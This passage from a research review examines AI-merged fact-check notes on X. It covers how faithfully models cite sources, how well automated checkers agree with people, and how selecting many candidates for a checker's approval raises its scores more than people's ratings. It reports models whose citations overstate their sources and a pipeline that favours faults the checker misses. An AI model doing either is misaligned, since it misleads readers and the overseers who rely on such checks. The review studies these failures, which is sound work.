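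Those last two figures suggest that the errors cluster. The 72 GPT-4 answers the doctor read had between four and five statements each. If 30 percent of statements failed at random, only about one in five answers of that length would have no failures, but just over half of GPT-4's answers had none. A publisher may therefore find a count of faulty notes more useful than a count of faulty claims.

The best current figures come from Zhang and colleagues' 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. A model wrote each question from a section of a medical guideline, so the evidence was always there to find, and performance on real questions could be worse. For each claim, the researchers asked whether it had an exact quotation, whether its quotations supported at least part of it, and whether they supported all of it. They also searched the guideline sections that the model had read for evidence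 it had failed to quote. The table shows percentages of each model's claims:

| Model | Has an exact quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 99 | 78 | 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 98 | 76 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 100 | 74 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98 | 98 | 37 | 85 |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 97 | 33 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57 | 47 | 25 | 39 |
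| GPT-4.1 mini | 36 | 32 | 13 | 29 |

The top five models score almost the same under a lenient standard but differ by up to 45 points under a strict one. The search narrows that gap to eight points. So these models differ much more in how completely they quote than in how well they keep to what they have read. The two small models still score low, partly because the search covered only claims that already had partial support, which excludes the many claims they left uncited.

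Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and a longer sentence needs more evidence. Sentence length explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length.

The larger models rarely gave quotations unrelated to their claims. Claude Opus 5 did so for two of its 645 quoted claims. Across all 14 models, only two of roughly 7,000 quoted claims contradicted their quotations. Claude Opus 5 had 401 quoted claims that their quotations did not fully support. Of these, 347 contained a detail that the quotation lacked. The other 54 made a recommendation stronger, applied it to more patients or presented an association as a cause. A merged note could lose caveats in the same way.

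Differences between the tasks may explain why irrelevant quotations were rare even though Guan found that more than a quarter of the credits for conflicting facts were wrong. Guidelines on cholesterol and diabetes mostly cover different topics, so a quotation from the wrong section is easy to notice. News articles about one event use the same names and places, as do notes on one post, so they are easier to confuse.

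Citation error rates are harder to interpret for research agents, which search through many sources before they write. Zhan and colleagues found that 10 to 15 percent of claims were unsupported, but they checked claims against the pooled sources, so their figure doesn't measure how many of the supported claims cited the wrong page.

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) also requires agents that analyze cryptocurrencies to rely on the correct source when several disagree. Prices change by the hour, so an agent can cite an old page that fully supports its figure and still be wrong. Human annotators found seven kinds of higher-level error that neither citation checks nor a model's quality scores caught reliably. A summary of the festival notes could have the same problem if it correctly cited three notes for a figure that the ticket count contradicts.

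### Sources that support a sentence and sources the model used

None of these checks can show whether the model relied on a source when it wrote a sentence, because the text would look the same either way.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that a cited passage can support a sentence even when the model did not have that passage while writing. They had ChatGPT answer factual questions without any documents, then used software to attach the closest passage it could find to each sentence. Those passages fully supported 27 percent of the sentences. The answers were almost as correct as those ChatGPT wrote with documents, so it had evidently learned many of the facts in training.

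van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find out what makes it add a citation. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model answered each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. Its instructions were to cite the document only if it had used it.

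At the end of the answer, the model can either open a citation bracket or end the sentence with a period. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket. They then copied the internal signals of one component at a time from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the change:

score = (preference after the swap − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

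Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, and copying one component's signal from the first run into the second raises the preference from −4 to −1.6. The score is then 2.4/8, or 0.3, which means that component alone restores 30 percent of the model's tendency to cite.

Citation apparently depends on several components working together. Corrupting one important component removed over 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent.

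One of the earliest conditions was a match between names. The model marked "Uganda" in the document, then carried that mark to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the signal at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss expected. It should have been among the most important signals if the model cited the document *because* it had taken the answer from it.

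They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite by using a shortcut that runs in parallel with writing the answer. In a merged note, such a shortcut could cite any of the three medical-debt notes for a sentence about medical debt, because all three cover that subject.

The components they found do influence citation. Amplifying them by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. The same change also helped on harder questions with several documents, but the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

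This evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions with a single document. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that the answer and the citation share some mechanisms. Their results give a reason to doubt that a citation records what the model used, but they don't show that larger models cite by matching names.

Hiding a note to see whether the summary changes tests more directly whether the model used it, but this can fail when notes repeat each other. If the model drew on both the court note and the blunt note for the same claim, hiding either one might change nothing, and it would look as if the model had used neither. Researchers would have to hide groups of similar notes as well as single ones.

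### How well checkers agree with people

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement between a checker and a person. Suppose 90 percent of claims are supported, and two checkers each pass 90 percent of claims at random. They will agree 82 percent of the time without reading anything. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

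In this case, checkers that agreed 90 percent of the time would have a kappa of only 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Checker | What it judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Gao and colleagues, 2023) | Whether the cited passages support a sentence | Kappa 0.70; 85% accuracy |
| The same classifier | Whether each citation contributes | Kappa 0.53; 78% accuracy |
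| GPT-4 (Wu and colleagues, 2024) | Whether one source supports one medical statement | 88% agreement with the majority of three doctors |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | How far quotations support a claim | Kappa 0.86 and 0.81 with two annotators |

GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. DeepSeek agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.85). So on short medical texts, a good general model can judge whether a source supports a claim about as consistently as a person can.

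The DeepSeek result warrants caution because both annotators were authors of the study and they labeled only 70 cases. The choice of judge also mattered. On the full set of claims, GPT-5 mini agreed with DeepSeek at a kappa of 0.79, but Grok 4.3 did so at only 0.65. A publisher who switched judges would reject a somewhat different set of notes.

The trained classifier in the table is older than the general models and was tested differently, which may explain why the general models seem to do better. On another task, scoring summaries of consultations, a trained judge did better. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlations between general models' scores and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. Averaged over all the ratings, the best general model's correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.48 for the study's own trained judge.

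Those correlations concern the quality of a summary, such as how neutral it was and how well it represented one person's view, so they don't show how well models judge whether a source supports a claim. Two people can reasonably rate the same summary differently, and each rating came from just one person, which limits how closely any judge could match it. Whether a note mentions eight weeks is a narrower question with a more definite answer. The low correlations are a good reason not to replace a support check with a single question about how good a summary is.

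Eswaran and colleagues found something similar in cryptocurrency reports. Their model judge didn't match people's exact scores, even with revised instructions, but it reliably identified critical failures. Such judges may be more useful for flagging critical failures than for ranking acceptable notes.

#### Indirect reasoning and partial support

Checkers do worse when no single passage confirms or refutes a claim. In the 2024 study of summaries of new novels, Kim and colleagues found that half of the unfaithful claims needed indirect reasoning to refute. One summary said a character stirred up tension with a palace servant, but the scene in the book only showed someone being protective. No line in the novel directly contradicts the summary, so a checker has to understand the scene.

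Readers had marked 69 of 723 claims as unfaithful. The best checker tested on these claims, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book as input, had an F1 score of 58 out of 100 for finding the unfaithful ones. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that a checker catches with the share of its flagged claims that are in fact unfaithful. A checker would get the same score if it caught 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 29 faithful ones.

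That model is now old, and a few short notes are far easier to check than a novel. But the checkers did worse when given only the passages readers had picked as evidence than when given the whole book, presumably because short passages left out context the readers had in mind. A checker for merged notes should therefore still see the complete notes and the post they answer.

The experiment also left out partly supported claims, because people's judgments of them are more subjective. Readers found more partly supported claims than unfaithful ones in the summaries by all five models that Kim and colleagues studied (6.7 versus 2.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus). So even the score of 58 doesn't cover partly supported claims, which were the more common problem in those summaries and the main one in Zhang and colleagues' much newer results.

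Their judge distinguished full from partial support, and its high agreement with the annotators covers that distinction. This is probably the most encouraging result for checking merged notes automatically, because many of the errors in such notes are sentences that would be true without one extra word.

#### When a system selects for the checker's approval

A checker's score becomes less reliable once a system uses it to choose which answer to publish. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one their classifier scored highest for citation recall. On factual questions, the classifier's score rose by 8.6 points, but the human score rose by only 4.6. On the Reddit questions, the classifier's score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. Selection improved the answers, but it also favored answers with faults the classifier missed.

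Guan found a milder version of this. CAMS filters its own sentences with one support model, and a similar model scored the resulting citation precision at 88 percent. A separate model not used in the filtering scored it at 84 percent. The two models' training data overlapped, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and only the human annotators provide a fully separate check.

Selecting from four answers caused a noticeable gap between the classifier and people. A Supernotes-style pipeline selects from 100.

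### Whether a checker could decide what gets published

Suppose a model writes 1,000 merged notes with three claims each, and 100 of the notes contain one unsupported claim. A gate rejects any note in which the checker flags a claim. With invented but plausible error rates, and errors that are independent of one another, the results would be:

| Checker | Unsupported claims it catches | Supported claims it wrongly flags | Sound notes that pass (of 900) | Faulty notes that pass (of 100) | Faulty share of passed notes |
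|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Fair | 85% | 15% | 553 | 11 | 1.9% |
| Good | 95% | 5% | 772 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Good, but weak on partial support | 50% | 5% | 772 | 45 | 5.5% |

Even the fair checker removes most of the faulty notes, but it also rejects nearly two-fifths of the sound ones. That loss matters much less in a pipeline with 100 candidate notes for one post, where dozens would remain, than it would if every rejected note were somebody's finished work. A strict check makes sense in such a pipeline, before the simulated jury chooses a winner.

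The last row is more worrying. A checker that detects invented facts but misses an added "unilaterally" or a dropped "may" would pass nearly half of the faulty notes. Its overall accuracy could still be very high, because most claims are supported and it would pass those correctly.

On present evidence, a current model is good enough to reject candidates before people see them. It could also show raters which clause looks doubtful and which note to compare it with. It isn't yet good enough to publish a note without human raters, because nobody has shown that it catches partial support and misattribution in short notes about the same event. It would also miss any mistakes the contributors made.

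A test of the gate could start from real Community Notes that current models have merged and cited. Researchers would leave some merged notes alone and plant one error in each of the others, choosing from a fixed list:

- a detail that no note contains
- a missing caveat
- a causal link between two separate facts
- a citation to the wrong note
- a claim that goes slightly beyond two notes read together

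They would also include correct sentences that need two notes for support, to measure how often the checker wrongly rejects them. At least three people who had not built the checker would label every claim as fully, partly or not supported, and then label its citations the same way. Their disagreements would show how much agreement to expect from a machine.

The results should give a separate miss rate for each kind of error. If the checker caught all of 60 examples of one kind, that would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of such errors. If it missed a few, the researchers would need a larger sample to show the same thing.

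Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the last stage should compare the pipeline's winning notes with random candidates. This would work like the proposed test for unsupported claims, except that both groups would come only from candidates that passed the gate. If the winners contained more errors, the jury would be favoring notes with mistakes that the checker misses, and X would need human readers to compare each winning note with its sources before displaying it.

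## Merged corrections compared with individual ones

Having people check every merged note against its sources is worthwhile only if merged notes are better than separate ones. "Better" could mean that people prefer the merged note, that X displays it more often, that its sources support more of its claims, or that readers end up with more accurate beliefs. Researchers have mostly measured the first two.

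### The Supernotes experiment

In a study by De and colleagues, 42 people gave 1,008 ratings comparing Supernotes with the best existing Community Note on each of 100 posts. In a follow-up, people compared Supernotes with merged notes picked at random from the model's candidates, which shows how much the simulated jury adds.

| Measure | Supernote | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice against the best existing note | 75.2% | 24.8% |
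| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Direct choice against a random merged note | 61.5% | 38.5% |

The preference over existing notes is too large to be explained by chance. Even if each participant's answers were counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about 13 points, and the low end of the range would still be 62 percent.

Both merging and selection seem to have contributed. In the Habermas Machine's preference formula, a 75.2 percent preference corresponds to a gap of 1.11 points, and a 61.5 percent preference to 0.47. If the two results can be compared directly, the gap between a random merged note and the best existing one is 0.64, which means people would prefer the random merged note about 65 percent of the time. A little over half of the Supernotes' advantage would then come from the merged text, and the rest from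 picking the most promising of 100 candidates.

De and colleagues included a post only if their scoring model already predicted that the Supernote would do better than the existing notes, so the 75.2 percent doesn't describe all posts with several notes. If the model had favored the Supernote on half of the eligible posts, and participants had split evenly on the other half, the preference across all the posts would have been about 63 percent. X could still sensibly apply the same rule and submit a merged note only when it looks likely to win.

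The average scores are also below 0.40, the approximate threshold for display. An average can't show how many individual notes would cross it, which is what matters for the shortage of displayed notes. That depends on how widely the scores vary. With invented spreads and scores that follow a normal distribution, the share above 0.40 would be:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Supernotes above 0.40 | Best existing notes above 0.40 |
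|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | Under 1% |
| 0.10 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.15 | 30% | 14% |

Merging would get roughly 5 to 16 more notes displayed per 100 posts. The threshold may be an unfair test of both kinds of note, because the scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, and there were only 1,008 ratings across 100 posts. With more ratings, both kinds might have scored higher.

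De and colleagues did not measure whether the Supernotes were faithful to the notes that went into them.

### Merging replies instead of notes

Many misleading posts have no notes to merge, but they usually have replies. In *Commenotes*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier to find replies that correct a post, then had a language model combine them into one note. They started with 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts. In the first two hours, posts drew an average of 277 replies, of which 24 counted as corrections, but contributors typically took 9.7 hours to write the first Community Note.

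In one test, 144 participants compared the merged replies with notes that X had displayed, using 60 posts. The displayed notes had won approval from contributors who usually disagree, so they should be harder to beat than the unpublished notes that Supernotes are meant to replace. Participants preferred Grok 4's notes to the displayed ones 70.1 percent of the time. Grok 4 was the best of four models, so its result somewhat overstates how well the method works, but most of the others also matched or beat the human notes. Most participants were Chinese, and people who use X in English might judge notes about American politics differently.

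The replies are a less reliable source of corrections than they seem. Zhang and colleagues report that 99.3 percent of the posts received a correction within two hours, but they used GPT-4o to label replies as corrections, and its labels matched human ones only 82 percent of the time in a sample of 150. A labeler that wrongly flagged 2 percent of replies would almost certainly find at least one "correction" on a post with 277 replies, even if there were none. In a later comparison, 79 percent of posts for which nobody had requested or written a note also had a supposed correction within two hours, though many of these posts were presumably not misleading.

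A model that merges replies to a post into one note could turn a joke or a mistaken objection into a confident correction. People who see only the post and the note would have trouble noticing this.

### Group statements and human mediators

In an experiment by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, the Habermas Machine did better than people at writing group statements. The researchers randomly chose one member of each group to act as mediator and write a statement for the others, who preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness.

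In this experiment, however, both texts were merged statements, because the mediator and the machine each combined the same opinions. The result suggests that the machine merges opinions somewhat better than an untrained member of the public. It doesn't show that a merged statement is better than the separate opinions, because participants never had to choose between the two.

In the Supernotes comparison, a model wrote the merged text and people wrote the unmerged text, so readers may have preferred the model's writing style regardless of what the text said.

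### AI-written notes without merging

A field study on X gives some idea of how much AI writing matters without merging. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer that researched posts with Grok and drafted notes with GPT-5 mini. It never received the existing notes, so it could not merge them. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes.

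| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated not helpful overall | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average helpfulness score, same raters for every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The human notes had a head start because X lets AI writers work on a post only after enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written two-thirds of the human notes before the AI note appeared. Earlier notes collect more ratings, which helps their scores, so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored higher, but so few ratings remained that only about 2 percent of either kind would have been displayed.

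On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning contributors both rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning contributors rated them only 0.01 higher. Under the bridging formula, extra approval from one side adds little to a note's helpfulness score, which may be why AI notes had a clear advantage in individual ratings but only a small one in that score.

Given that small advantage, at least some of the Supernotes' lead probably comes from having a model write the note. Once the raters were the same, AI notes led by 0.03 without any merging, while Supernotes led by 0.08. The studies used different models, posts and raters, so the difference between these figures is only a rough estimate of what merging adds.

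AI notes also had a weakness that merging might reduce. Raters who criticized AI notes were more likely to say that the post did not need a note (37 percent, compared with 26 percent for human notes), often because the model had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. A merged note starts from the claims of contributors who already thought the post needed correcting. They can be wrong too, but they are more likely than a model to recognize a joke.

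### Collaborative Notes on X

The Collaborative Notes that Grok drafts and revises are the largest test on X of combining contributors' input with AI writing. De and colleagues (2026) collected all the Collaborative Notes up to May 5, 2026, a total of 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Contributors had given 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

Revision appeared to help. On average, the last version of a note had a higher helpfulness score than the first, and the best version scored higher still. Scores often rose and fell between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three.

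Part of this improvement may be luck. A note with only a handful of ratings can score too low by chance, and the system revises notes more readily when they score badly. Such a note would tend to score better the next time even if Grok had changed nothing important. The highest of several uncertain scores is also usually an overestimate, which favors the best version. If seven equally good drafts received scores that differed only by chance, the highest would typically be 1.35 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.56 for the higher of two.

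Comparing different kinds of suggestion gives more convincing evidence. De and colleagues examined 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. They accounted for the starting score and the number of suggestions.

| Kind of suggestion adopted | Associated change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| Comment on the rules, such as whether the post needs a note | +0.086 |
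| Challenge to a claim | +0.085 |
| Change to wording or layout | +0.081 |
| Request for more context | Positive, but possibly due to chance |
| Criticism of a source | Positive, but possibly due to chance |

A gain of 0.085 is about a fifth of the score a note needs to be displayed. Suggestions from very active raters were associated with slightly larger gains, and those from strongly partisan raters with smaller ones. However, the 285 revisions are only about 3 percent of the total, and they probably attracted more attention than most, since both versions needed enough ratings to receive a score.

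Despite these gains, few Collaborative Notes were shown to the public. Only 1.8 percent achieved helpful status, compared with 9.0 percent of human notes and 14.1 percent of notes that AI writers produced alone. The 1.8 percent may count each version of a note separately, which would make the gap look larger than it is. But even if every successful version was on a different post, X would have displayed a Collaborative Note on only 3.3 percent of the posts for which one was written.

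#### Too few ratings

The median Collaborative Note had 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for human notes and 12 for AI-only notes. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X displays it, so more than half of the Collaborative Notes had little chance of being shown, regardless of quality.

The shortage of ratings may explain all of the gap or only part of it. Miller and colleagues report that 10.4 percent of human notes with at least ten ratings or a settled status were rated helpful in June 2026. If Collaborative Notes did equally well once they had enough ratings, their overall rate of 1.8 percent would mean that about 17 percent of them had enough. If 40 percent had enough, only 4.5 percent of those would have been rated helpful, less than half the human rate. The median of five ratings is compatible with both scenarios, so we can't tell how much the shortage explains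 without knowing the share of notes that reached ten ratings.

Ratings also affect whether X displays a note publicly, and public display attracts more ratings. Some Collaborative Notes may have few ratings because raters didn't like them enough for X to display them.

#### Different posts and raters

Most of the posts with a Collaborative Note had no other note. These posts may have been harder to check, or fewer people may have seen them, which would explain both the missing notes and the missing ratings. De and colleagues found that Collaborative Notes did worse on every topic they examined, so an unusual mix of topics is not the reason.

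The AI-only notes had an advantage of their own, because their writers can choose promising posts. Miller and colleagues describe how the largest AI writer uses a model to predict which posts will get a helpful note. It keeps only 17 percent of the posts on its biggest list of candidates. Collaborative Notes instead begin with a request from a top writer, who may be asking because the post is difficult.

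The people rating Collaborative Notes were different too. They had more polarized rating histories, which makes it harder to reach the agreement the system requires. They had also rated nearly four times as many notes on average, and 83 percent had earned the right to write notes themselves. Some contributors rejected the whole idea, and 4.8 percent of suggestions objected to the use of AI.

The fairest available comparison would use only the 23.5 percent of posts that had both a Collaborative Note and another note, so that the notes being compared are about the same post. Researchers could also count only raters who judged both notes, as Li and Bakker did.

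Collaborative Notes can be useful despite their low success rate. Of the posts that displayed one, 65.9 percent displayed no other note, so most of the successes added a correction where there would have been none. But because most of the posts had no other notes to combine, the study provides little evidence about whether merging existing notes works.

### Approval and support from sources

All of these comparisons rely on people's approval. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether approved notes represent their sources correctly. They took 634 human-written health notes that contributors had rated helpful and 634 rated not helpful. GPT-4.1 judged whether the linked evidence was relevant and, if so, whether the note represented it correctly.

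| Result of the check | Notes rated helpful | Notes rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is relevant | 89% | 71% |
| Evidence is relevant and the note represents it correctly | 75% | 44% |

Notes that contributors had approved as helpful were much more likely to pass the check, but a quarter of them failed. The equal samples of helpful and other notes make approval look like a better filter than it is, because helpful notes outnumbered the others by four to one among all the health notes with a settled status. If the same failure rates applied to all of them, about 64 percent of the notes that failed would be ones that contributors had approved.

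In one example, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had found irreversible heart damage in 90 percent of vaccinated people. Contributors approved a note that linked to the association's website, but the linked page was about obesity, diabetes and kidney disease, and did not mention COVID vaccines. Anyone who opened the link to check the evidence should have noticed this.

A note can be right even when its link doesn't support it, and the heart note may well have been right. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97 percent of the Community Notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Contributors may be good at recognizing false claims about vaccines from what they already know, but much less careful about checking whether the link supports the note. If so, approval is better evidence of a note's accuracy than of its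 faithfulness to its sources.

GPT-4.1 probably made some mistakes, for instance by overlooking support elsewhere on a long page. Two experts reviewed 89 helpful notes that GPT-4.1 had judged relevant but incorrect, and sorted the errors into unsupported claims, misread sources and overly broad conclusions. Their review makes it more likely that the errors are real, but it wasn't an independent test of GPT-4.1's judgments because the experts were looking for the cause of each error.

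Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over factual accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not measure fluency. Contributors may instead have approved some of the faulty notes because they agreed with the notes' conclusions or didn't open the links.

Their experiment also gives some support for AI-written notes. When larger models wrote new notes from the same links, they represented the evidence correctly more often than the contributors had. GPT-4.1 passed both checks 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the human notes in the helpful group. GPT-4.1 was judging its own notes, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same. Some smaller models did worse than people, and the weakest passed 57 percent. A merging system that read the linked pages as well as the notes might therefore correct some of the contributors' errors.

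### What raters check

Ratings and tags don't record whether anyone opened a link, so they are only indirect evidence of how readers use citations. Li and Bakker found that 58 percent of raters who approved of AI notes credited them with good sources, compared with 51 percent for human notes. Raters who criticized AI notes were less likely than critics of human notes to call the notes argumentative or biased. But critics marked AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate (24 and 23 percent), so raters seem to have approved of AI notes more for their sourcing and tone than for greater accuracy.

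Outside ratings of news outlets and websites support the raters' judgment of the sources, since the AI notes linked to somewhat more reliable ones. They cited Reuters nearly five times as often as people did, while people relied more on other posts on X. However, raters can recognize a Reuters link from its address without reading the article.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, found that when a post was harder to check, raters were more likely to say that the note missed key points. They were no more likely to call the note incorrect or complain about its sources. The researchers suggest that evidence on difficult claims is often incomplete, so no note can rebut them neatly.

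Another possibility is that raters criticize what they can see without doing research. A rater who knows the subject may easily notice a missing point, but would have to read a source to notice that it was misused. The pattern fits either explanation. The effect was also small, and testing five kinds of complaint or praise would produce a result like this by chance about one time in eight.

If the pattern is real, merging notes has a clear purpose, because it is a direct way to fill in missing points. AI writing alone doesn't seem to do this. In Li and Bakker's data, raters reported missing key points in about 39 percent of critical ratings, whether a person or a model had written the note.

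Contributors' suggestions on Collaborative Notes support the same conclusion about sources. Grok adopted criticisms of sources more often than any other kind of suggestion, but those changes did not reliably raise the next version's score, whereas changes to wording and layout did. The sample is small, and better sources may have helped a little. Still, training a model on such ratings would reward better wording more than better evidence.

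### Approval and changes in belief

A correction is meant to inform readers, but people may prefer a note that does this less well. The medical-debt Supernote could inform readers well or badly. It mentions the plan for credit reports, which gives readers something true to remember in place of the false promise. But the same sentence might leave some readers with the vague impression that Biden is dealing with medical debt, and so that the promise is roughly right. The court note is less balanced but harder to misunderstand.

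The Supernotes experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because De and colleagues asked participants to rate and choose notes but didn't ask what they believed about the posts. Studies of notes on X do show effects on behavior. Miller and colleagues cite one in which reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. These results are a good reason to display more notes, which merging may help with. But both figures measure the effect of having a note rather than none, so they don't establish whether a merged note corrects people better than a single one.

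### A trial of merged and single notes

A decisive trial would show people different notes on the same posts. It would need five versions of each note, so that researchers could tell the effects of merging, AI writing and selection apart:

| Version | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing human note | – | Starting point |
| A model's rewrite of that note | Best existing note | AI writing |
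| Merged note picked at random from 100 candidates | The model's rewrite | Merging |
| Merged note with the highest predicted approval | Random merged note | Selection |
| Merged note written by a person | Random merged note | Human and AI merging |

The researchers would draw the posts at random from those with at least two human notes, before the scoring model had made any predictions. About 300 posts would be enough to give the trial roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if X's formula would display 10 percent of the single notes and 18 percent of the merged ones.

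With 20 ratings for every version, the trial would need 30,000 ratings. That would take 1,250 people if each rated 24 notes, as the Supernotes participants did on average. The raters should include contributors from both camps that usually disagree on X. Each person would see only one version for any post, since reading one note could change how they judge another. All the notes would have the same length limit and format, with no sign of who or what had written them.

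Participants would say how likely they thought the post's claim was to be true before reading the note, after reading it, and a week later. Another group would see the posts without notes. Everyone would also answer a question about a detail that merging could distort, such as whether a ban on medical debt in credit reports was already in force. Software would record which links people opened and for how long.

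A separate team would check the notes without seeing the ratings or knowing which version they were reading. They would compare every claim with the contributors' notes and then with the linked pages, using both a strict and a lenient standard. They would also look for missing caveats.

The researchers could then see whether notes with unsupported claims received less approval. But such notes might also be clearer or shorter, which would hide any loss of approval caused by the error. To isolate the error's effect, they would make two versions of some notes that differed by a single change, such as adding "unilaterally", dropping "may" or turning "plans to ban" into "has banned". Different people would rate each version.

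The last test would show whether choosing the most appealing of 100 candidates removes such errors or favors them. If the altered copies scored at least as high as the originals, X would need to check merged notes against their sources before asking anyone to rate them, even if people strongly preferred merged notes to single ones.
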